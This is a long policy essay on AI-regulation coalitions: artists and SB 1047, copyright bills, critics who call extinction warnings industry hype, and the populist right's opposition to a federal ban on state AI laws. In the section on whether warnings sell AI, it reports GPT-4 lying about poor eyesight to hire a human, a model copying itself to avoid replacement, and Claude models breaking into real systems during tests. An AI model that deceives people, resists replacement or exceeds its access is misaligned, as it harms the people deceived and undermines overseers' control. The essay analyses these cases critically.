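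Artists could support the bill without accepting the safety advocates' whole argument. The comedian Adam Conover recorded a video for the campaign in which he dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing." He still wanted Newsom to sign, because he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. AI ethics critics had made similar criticisms of extinction warnings, but Conover drew a different conclusion about the bill.

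It is hard to judge how much of this enthusiasm was spontaneous. One of the signers wrote the Hollywood letter, according to a person in contact with the group who spoke anonymously to The Verge. But the bill's sponsors also ran a web page, *Help spread the word!*, that asked creators and influencers to post short videos and offered them talking points or a draft script. Most campaigns do this, though it means the number of celebrity posts partly reflects how well the sponsors recruited.

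### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

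Part of this reasoning resembles the ethics critics' view that the danger lies in how people use a system. Newsom probably had other reasons for the veto. Google, Meta, OpenAI and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had written against the bill, though Anthropic had said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom told an audience at a technology conference that AI was "a space where we dominate and I want to maintain our dominance." He also asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

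That distinction favored the performers' own bills over the one they were now supporting. In the veto message, Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, and he listed deepfakes among the problems the legislature had addressed. Before the veto, The Verge's anonymous contact said a few of the Hollywood supporters felt "Newsom has played them" by signing the replica bills with great publicity so that the public would think he had dealt with AI. Others trusted him to sign. There is no evidence that he planned this, but he could refuse performers a third law more easily after giving them two.

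Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the endorsements. SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood signers gave theirs after the legislature had voted, so they cannot explain the bill's passage. The endorsements may have made it more awkward for Newsom to refuse outright. On the day of the veto, he announced that he would work on AI safeguards with Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist who had opposed the bill, and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower successor. Support from AI scientists, unions and employees of the leading laboratories could explain these steps as easily as support from actors could.

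Safety advocates gained allies in SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. Sean Astin, who played Sam in *The Lord of the Rings*, wrote California Governor Gavin Newsom a detailed personal letter arguing that only SB 1047 would regulate the largest models. By October 2025, Astin was the union's president.

### Did safety groups return the support?

The artists' next bill, AB 412, gave safety groups a chance to return their support. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan presented it in March 2025, and its sponsors were SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA). The bill would let copyright owners find out whether a company had trained a generative model on their work. AB 2013 already required developers to publish a general summary of their training data, but an illustrator who wanted to know about a particular drawing still had to sue, which the Senate Judiciary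 Committee's analysis called "simply out of the question for many artists."

The version before that committee in June 2026 required a developer to accept requests through its website and answer within 30 days with a list of any registered works it found in its training data. If the developer failed to answer, the copyright owner could sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever was greater, and each further day of delay counted as another violation. The bill would not have banned training on copyrighted work or required payment for it.

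More than 23,000 people registered their support. *standing strong* (2026), an artist's account of the June hearing, describes illustrators, voice actors and high school students filling the room and the corridor outside. Many had paid their own way to Sacramento. They waited two hours to each say one sentence of support at a microphone.

Two witnesses spoke against the bill. One feared that small companies could not afford to trace everything in their data. The other, Adam Eisgrau of the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that California should not act while federal courts were still deciding whether such training was legal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed the bill. Alajaji (2026) wrote for the foundation that the many pending lawsuits showed copyright holders to be "neither powerless nor unprotected," but the committee's staff concluded roughly the opposite about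 individual artists.

The committee approved AB 412 by 12 votes to 0. In August the bill went to the suspense file, where California's appropriations committees set bills aside before releasing or rejecting them in batches. The committee held AB 412 there on August 13, which ended its chances of passing that session.

Safety organizations were much less visible in the fight over AB 412 than performers had been in the campaign for SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety did not sponsor AB 412, and every organization that *standing strong* names in the line of supporters was a union, a labor federation or an artists' association. The outside help came from groups concerned with more than catastrophic risks from AI. The Transparency Coalition, a policy group, testified for the bill, according to its article *California Assembly approves AI Copyright Transparency Act, bill now moves to Senate*. In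 2024 a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns on human rights, had joined the voice actors in a letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013 (NAVA, 2024).

Safety advocates had a defensible reason to hold back, because telling an illustrator which drawings a company used does little to prevent a catastrophe. But performers had supported SB 1047 even though it did just as little for illustrators.

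The voting records suggest that the two groups have more in common than their aims would imply.

| Bill | Whom it would bind | Sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | Companies that hire performers | SAG-AFTRA | Passed the Senate 37–1; signed in September 2024 |
| AB 1836 | Makers of works that replicate dead performers | SAG-AFTRA | Signed in September 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Developers of the most expensive AI models | Center for AI Safety and others | Passed the Assembly 48–16; vetoed in September 2024 |
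| AB 412 | Developers of generative AI models | SAG-AFTRA, NAVA, Concept Art Association | Passed the Assembly 45–16; held in a Senate committee in August 2026 |

The bills that became law put their duties mainly on people who use AI to copy performers. The two that failed, SB 1047 on catastrophic risk and AB 412 on copyright, put demanding duties on AI developers, and the difference in subject made little difference to the outcome. AB 2013 fits this pattern fairly well, since it applied to developers but required only a summary. Four or five bills are too few to prove much, but the two failed bills did share some of the same opposition. Chamber of Progress, which testified against AB 412, had also fought SB 1047 and released an AI-generated rock song urging Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down."

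### Artists' campaigns in 2026

Artists have since formed larger organizations that focus mostly on creative work. In December 2025, 18 film, television and media professionals launched the Creators Coalition on AI with more than 500 signatories. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists its four priorities: consent and payment for the use of creative work, protection of jobs, safeguards against misuse and deepfakes, and human authorship. The coalition says it does not oppose AI outright. One of its founders, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said the threat came from AI companies' unethical business practices rather than the technology itself.

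Early in 2026, more than 800 musicians, actors and writers, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, joined a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation." Its organizer, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of creators, unions and industry groups that wants AI companies to license the work they use and praises those that already do. According to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*, the campaign promises that "advanced, rapidly developing AI" can coexist with creators' rights. Many safety advocates fear rapid development, and AI companies could meet the campaign's demands without slowing it. Disney had already made a $1 billion deal that involved investing in OpenAI and licensing Disney characters for OpenAI's video generator.

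The overlap with AI safety is clearer among individuals than among organizations. Gordon-Levitt campaigned for SB 1047, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence and joined both of the newer campaigns. In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, his reasons for signing include chatbots that "seduce your kids" and authoritarian government, and he says companies want to build a product that does everything because it will make the most money. Like safety advocates, he asked for proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. The film director Daniel Kwan also signed the superintelligence statement and belongs to the Creators Coalition.

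### The British retreat on copyright

British artists have forced the clearest change in government policy. In December 2024 the government began a consultation on how copyright should apply to AI training. It preferred to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out. Artists and publishers said opting out would be impractical and the plan would devalue their work. Of more than 10,000 people who responded, 3% supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

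That percentage does not measure general public opinion. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most of them reflecting the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and notes that many used or adapted template letters. The organized pressure still worked. The two Houses of Parliament passed a data bill back and forth over copyright and AI until the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a full report by March 18, 2026.

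In the report, the government gave up its plan, writing that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward." It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI. Artists cannot claim all the credit, because some AI companies and researchers also disliked the plan, which they thought was stricter than the rules in other countries.

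They also won less than many of them had asked for. The government left British copyright law unchanged for now and did not adopt the option of requiring licenses in all cases. It proposed to work with industry on "best practice" for disclosing training data before considering a law, and it promised to explore new protection against digital replicas, possibly including a legal right to one's own voice and likeness. Even a stricter law might not slow frontier AI much, because the government expects most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules.

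## Journalists and critics who see extinction warnings as industry hype

Journalists and academics have charged since at least the spring of 2023 that much of the talk about a robot uprising is marketing. The comedian Adam Conover later repeated the charge, though he supported California's safety bill. Most of the people who developed the charge think lawmakers should set extinction warnings aside and deal with the harm AI is already doing. Many of them write or broadcast for audiences that distrust AI companies, and safety advocates hope to find allies among those audiences.

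### The charge, from the people who make it

Brian Merchant made an early version of the hype argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a column about the excitement around ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute's request for a pause. Sam Altman had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology OpenAI was building, and Merchant concluded that executives kept saying such things about their own products because fear was good for sales. He expected most of the money to come from businesses, which would buy the technology for fear that their competitors would, while ordinary users would try a chatbot out of curiosity. He drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely for fear of missing out. He added that anyone seriously worried about a powerful technology would not attach it to a search engine open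 to billions of people.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, put more weight on regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they name wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software among the real dangers. They accuse company labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios." Their example is the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Bender and Hanna consider toothless. They are critical of both optimists and pessimists about advanced AI, whom they see as "flip sides of the same coin," in the words of KQED's introduction to an interview with them.

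The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization, is more concerned with AI companies' power than with their salesmanship. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) treats artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, as a mythology that companies use to override other arguments. If people believe the technology is about to cure all disease or end the world, questions about wages, electricity prices and monopoly can seem petty, and the few companies able to build it can seem indispensable. This argument would hold even if executives believed their own warnings and their products worked as advertised. The institute wants campaigners to fight over who controls AI and who benefits from it.

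These critics make three claims: that extinction warnings make AI products look more impressive, that they lead to rules favoring the largest companies, and that they draw attention and resources away from present harms. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. The first depends on what companies say and how it affects their sales or share price, the second on which laws the companies support, and the third on whether concern, money or legislation for present harms falls as talk of extinction rises. AI could be dangerous even if all three were true, because a company can profit from a correct warning.

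### Whether the warnings sell AI

Some of the most frightening stories about AI leave out details that would make the models look less impressive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares two of these stories with the transcripts. In the first, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, one of the visual puzzles websites use to block software, so it hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. GPT-4 did invent the eyesight excuse. The account in OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's training and failures, omits the researchers' instructions.

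The second story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. In the transcripts, a researcher had ordered the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and supplied an email explaining how it might copy itself. The Quanta essay calls such stories "marketing copy."

The missing instructions matter less to the safety advocates' argument than to the claim that models have acquired a will to survive, because the advocates' argument requires only that a model pursue a goal somebody gave it. Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize it had to survive to achieve that goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disagreed, saying that a person sent for a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. But she also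 said that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects even if they were only playing a role.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026, and it did not require AI models to have a will to survive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

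In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) question the sincerity of people who warn about extinction. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they say such people ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, but that instead we see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models." This is a fair challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic, which warn of catastrophe while training larger models, but it doesn't apply to PauseAI, which wants the training to stop. Marketing also can't explain where the idea of AI catastrophe came from, since Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about it more than a decade before OpenAI existed.

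Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is another case that the marketing theory does not easily explain. According to Fortune (2026), his post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to promote them. A critic could reply that Coxon still told a large audience how powerful the companies' products were. But by that standard every warning is an advertisement, whoever gives it, and the critic would need evidence that warnings raise sales.

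Such evidence is hard to find. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, acknowledge that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion as talk of extinction also grew, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both. Some people in the industry seem to think the warnings are bad for business. Willison (2026) quotes an AI company leader who agreed that the public dislikes AI, but denied that leaders' warnings were the main cause and rejected suggestions that Anthropic run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin."

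The journalist Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, suggests that the warnings are aimed at investors. He expects them to grow louder as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business prepare to go public and need to justify their valuations. This is more plausible than the idea that fear attracts ordinary customers, because an investor may pay more for a company whose product could transform the economy, even dangerously. The writer Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, objects to the warnings for reasons that don't depend on whether they make the companies money. He calls this publicity "doom trolling" and thinks it is hypocritical and harms the mental health of the millions of people who read it.

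### Who gains from the rules

Critics differ over how the warnings are supposed to help large companies. Bode says the companies want rules that hinder smaller or foreign competitors. Bender and Hanna give the example of the 2023 commitments, which were too weak to burden anyone.

The record fits Bender and Hanna's version better than Bode's. Most of the large companies were willing to discuss catastrophe and make voluntary promises, then fought a binding law. Bode's version did have some support early on. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and a license would be easier for OpenAI to afford than for a startup. But SB 1047, the first major bill prompted by the warnings, put its costs on the largest developers rather than startups.

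Swoboda and colleagues doubt that extinction warnings gave AI executives their influence. They argue that executives have dominated policy debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and resources they already had. The argument is reasonable on that point, but it doesn't answer AI Now, which objects to the companies' power wherever it came from.

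Safety advocates can only partly answer AI Now. Outside testing and liability would reduce what companies can decide for themselves. However, a law that applies above a computing threshold would still let a handful of companies go on building frontier models, and a pause might protect the leading companies by stopping rivals from overtaking them. Someone whose main worry is concentrated power could reasonably prefer antitrust law or public ownership, which safety advocates don't usually demand.

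### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim has had influential supporters. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The responsible committee did not, however, rule out a catastrophe.

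Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract individual readers from the harms AI already causes. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

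The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. A lower P value means that chance alone would be less likely to produce a difference that large, and researchers usually count a result as significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values for the large number of tests they ran.

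| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier study | Change in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The only significant change was an increase in concern. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

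Some safety advocates consider the question settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on a forum many of them read, says the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The cautious interpretation is right, because participants only read a few headlines and filled in a questionnaire. People can become more worried about extinction and present harms at the same time, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both, and a committee has limited hearing days. Talk of extinction could therefore draw resources and attention away from present harms such as bias, even if readers remain just as concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats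 the effects on public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Swoboda and colleagues address some of these questions by breaking the distraction argument into premises. Critics say talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy, turns public discussion toward the future and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would harm work on present problems. They judge the argument "largely unsupported." Risto Uuk, who wrote the paper with six others, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

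The best evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms comes from legislation. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Congress doesn't fit the claim very well either. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) complain that Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI forums entirely to extinction risk, but other forums dealt with work, elections and privacy.

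Critics who call extinction risk a distraction have a better case on money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The grants created a supply of trained people for laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Researchers who study biased hiring software might well envy that funding. But it distracted from their work only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to them, and donors drawn to extinction risk might have funded work on pandemics instead.

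Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, because removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Britain made such a choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name also suited a government that was talking more about national security and less about ethics, so extinction warnings are not the only possible cause. Still, critics fear this sort of decision, and a survey of newspaper readers would not detect it.

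### The journalists' own stake

News coverage seems to favor present harms rather than crowd them out. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the dangers that journalists write about with those in a large collection of research papers. Researchers often write about technical failures and limitations, while journalists write more about visible harms, such as lost income, environmental damage and criminal misuse. Misinformation, which ranks seventh in the research papers, is more prominent in the news.

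Journalists have their own reasons to resent AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, and the case was still pending in November 2026. Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025 while telling employees it was embracing AI. Later that year the NewsGuild, a union of American journalists, began a campaign called "News, Not Slop" for limits on AI in newsrooms.

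These interests conflict, which is one reason it is unclear how much they influence what journalists write. The Atlantic and Vox Media, then the publisher of The Verge, licensed their articles to OpenAI in 2024, so both earned money from an industry that some of their writers attack. A publisher suing over lost readers has to argue that chatbots are good enough to replace its articles, which contradicts the claim that they are useless. An editor who wanted to hurt AI companies could also do so by printing extinction warnings as easily as by mocking them.

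News outlets' preference for visible harm doesn't settle whether self-interest shapes their coverage, since news is mostly about things that have happened. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* sorts coverage by country and politics, but a better test of self-interest would compare outlets suing AI companies with outlets selling to them, before and after each lawsuit or contract.

Some outlets that take extinction risk seriously have financial ties too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer and also funds reporting in Understanding AI, whose author disclosed the funding and said the center had no influence over the articles. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Merchant calls Transformer an "effective altruist AI newsletter." Effective altruism is a charitable movement whose donors have funded much of the work on AI safety.

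### The belief that AI does not work

Some critics go beyond calling AI oversold and say it is fake or useless. Dan Kagan-Kans argues in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that this has become the standard view among left-wing intellectuals and on networks such as Bluesky. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine." A social media post saying that ChatGPT knows nothing and "autocompletes sentences" received more than 70,000 likes. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI in measured terms, cut back his posts on Bluesky because discussing AI there was "really fraught."

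The idea has a serious academic origin. Language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots," meaning that they produce plausible sentences without knowing what the sentences mean. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Transformer's article objects that no test result could disprove such a claim, and that many people who repeat it mistake it for a measurement of what AI can do.

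Safety advocates can accept Bender's philosophical claim, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands the word "hospital." But their whole case for regulation rests on growing capability, so they have to reject the claim that the programs are useless or have stopped improving. If AI is a bubble about to burst, there is no reason to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons, and the sensible policy is to wait. The magazine *n+1* predicted in the fall of 2025 that improvement would stall, but three much stronger models came out within weeks.

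As of late 2026, the claim that AI can't do difficult work is false. In July, a Claude model working with one researcher found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49. The models could not have copied these results, because the attack was previously unknown and the physics answers were unpublished.

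The models still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

A person can accept all this and still see little benefit in AI. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, said after the November elections that "the benefits are not real," as quoted by Willison. He was talking about whether the products make ordinary lives better, which breaking a signature scheme doesn't do. Most chatbot users, however, told YouGov they found the tools at least somewhat helpful.

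AI can also hurt people without working well. Bender and Hanna write that it will not replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier." Kelly Hayes's interview with Merchant, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, starts from the idea that a technology can remake the world without working particularly well. If an employer replaces translators with mediocre software, for example, the translators lose their jobs just as they would if the software were good. This is a good argument for labor protections, but it gives no reason to worry about loss of control, which would require much better software.

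Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, thinks the belief survives because it protects other beliefs. Many people on the left see technology companies as superficial and their leaders as thieves. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Ball, who argues that if AI can go beyond the material the companies took, it "breaks this load-bearing conception of the tech industry." His theory fits some of the anger on Bluesky, but that anger is not evidence that people deny what AI can do. When a researcher published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts, the main objection was that nobody had asked for consent, according to Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*. A person can object to that while believing that AI works extremely well.

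The disbelief also has simpler explanations. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't share that disbelief, told Transformer that the technology industry lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, pointed to executives who build a product they say might destroy the world. People new to the subject conclude that these executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

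Kagan-Kans made a broader version of Ball's complaint, and Merchant replied that the left was winning the argument over AI. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, a writer on the left, found the reply persuasive but still mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Merchant also regards most of this conversation as advertising for the industry, according to Aftermath. When an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment raised the possibility that AI is useless, however, he said he would "definitely not go so far."

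How people can argue about extinction risk depends on whether they agree that AI works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze interviews from Lex Fridman's technology podcast, and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk seldom differed over current facts or basic values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about what will happen next. New evidence might narrow that disagreement. A safety advocate and someone who considers AI fake would first have to agree on what AI can do now.

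### Sanders and the labor left

Bernie Sanders wants to stop AI companies from building data centers, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting the industry. But his warnings about extinction have annoyed people who agree with him about almost everything else. Merchant, who thinks these warnings alienate part of the labor left, told Understanding AI that many in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. They already find Sanders's criticism of employers useful. Warnings about runaway machines add nothing to that criticism, and to some of them sound like the industry's sales pitch.

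Bender and Hanna spent most of a podcast episode in May 2026 discussing a panel on existential risk that Sanders had hosted. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, described Sanders's "descent into doomerism" and blamed it on the idea that the enemy of one's enemy must be a friend. Maréchal's more substantial objection was that people who fear rogue AI attribute the danger to the machine, though nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs made decisions. In Maréchal's view, this takes attention off the people who build AI and profit from it.

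The objection applies to some safety writing, but not very well to Sanders. In the first clip the hosts played, he said "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train with no brakes. Bender conceded that another speaker, the AI researcher David Krueger, sounded as if he was holding the companies accountable. She suspected this was how safety advocates had won Sanders over.

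Sanders's emphasis on existential risk may be weakening his appeal. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. So far, though, union leaders still appear with him. A few weeks before the podcast, Maréchal had attended a press conference that Sanders held with leaders of unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. By Maréchal's account, Sanders's opening remarks included a few phrases typical of "doomers," and the rest of the event was about workers losing their livelihoods and their political power.

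## The populist right and the defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little, both opposed a federal plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Republicans held Congress and the White House, the largest technology companies wanted the ban, and on the morning of June 30 it seemed to have enough votes in the Senate. Early the next day, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Donald Trump's tax bill. Safety advocates badly wanted this result because Congress had passed no law on frontier models and the states might. How much they contributed to it is still disputed.

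### What the populist right has against AI

Right-wing criticism of AI often starts with concern for children. For *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who spent more than 20 years as a teacher and school counselor. The Texas legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI when Paxton heard about the federal ban, which would have undone it. The legislature meets only every other year, so Texas could not have responded until 2027. "I just think it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids," Paxton said. But she also wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state, and she did not oppose the ban because she wanted strict rules for AI developers.

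Religious critics come closer to the safety advocates' main concern. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's broadcast *War Room*, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors." He particularly opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond human limits. Most groups hostile to AI object to some use of it, but these critics object to superintelligence itself and would presumably still object if engineers could prove it safe. Other Christians are less wary, including ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly."

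That September, speakers raised many of these complaints at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of nationalist politicians and intellectuals in Washington. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who also fears human extinction from AI, warned of mass unemployment followed by "UBI-based communism," in which the government would support everyone with a universal basic income. Senator Josh Hawley attacked the transhumanism of the industry's leaders as un-American. Speakers also warned of the destruction of humanity and complained about sexualized chatbots, the suppression of conservative opinions online and rule by Silicon Valley executives with no loyalty to the nation.

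Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, feared that a ban on state rules would help developers take private land for data centers. She posted that using eminent domain "to link the future Skynet is not very Republican." Greene also called the ban a violation of states' rights, an argument that appealed to many Republicans who did not oppose AI, including governors who praised Trump's goal of American dominance in the technology.

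Throughout the fight over the ban, populists on the right distrusted the AI companies. Many Trump supporters remember that social media companies suspended his accounts in 2021, and they expect the same people to use AI against them. Bannon told The Verge that he was "not against AI" but against leaving it, unregulated, to four people: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser. He later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the list. The populists had already fought some of these men over visas for foreign engineers.

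The populists can also put a safety argument in terms their own audience likes. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes a September 2026 debate against the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale in which Allen called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies." He seems to have meant that year's incidents in which AI models broke into real companies during tests, which a safety researcher would call evidence about loss of control.

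### The ban and Blackburn's compromise

In 2024 the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and a House committee then put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending changes. Supporters said Congress needed time to write one national set of rules, and that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets in the meantime. They also thought a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up.

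The House passed the bill before much opposition had formed. On June 3 Greene admitted that she had voted for it without knowing it contained the ban, and threatened to vote against the final version unless the Senate removed it. The Senate's rules for budget bills exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the ban's supporters tied it to federal money that states would lose if they kept enforcing AI laws. The amount was disputed. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, cites $42 billion in broadband grants, while Nguyen describes a $500 million fund for AI.

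Microsoft and Meta made the ban a top priority, and Sacks and another White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and about 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to Congress to reject it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the ban.

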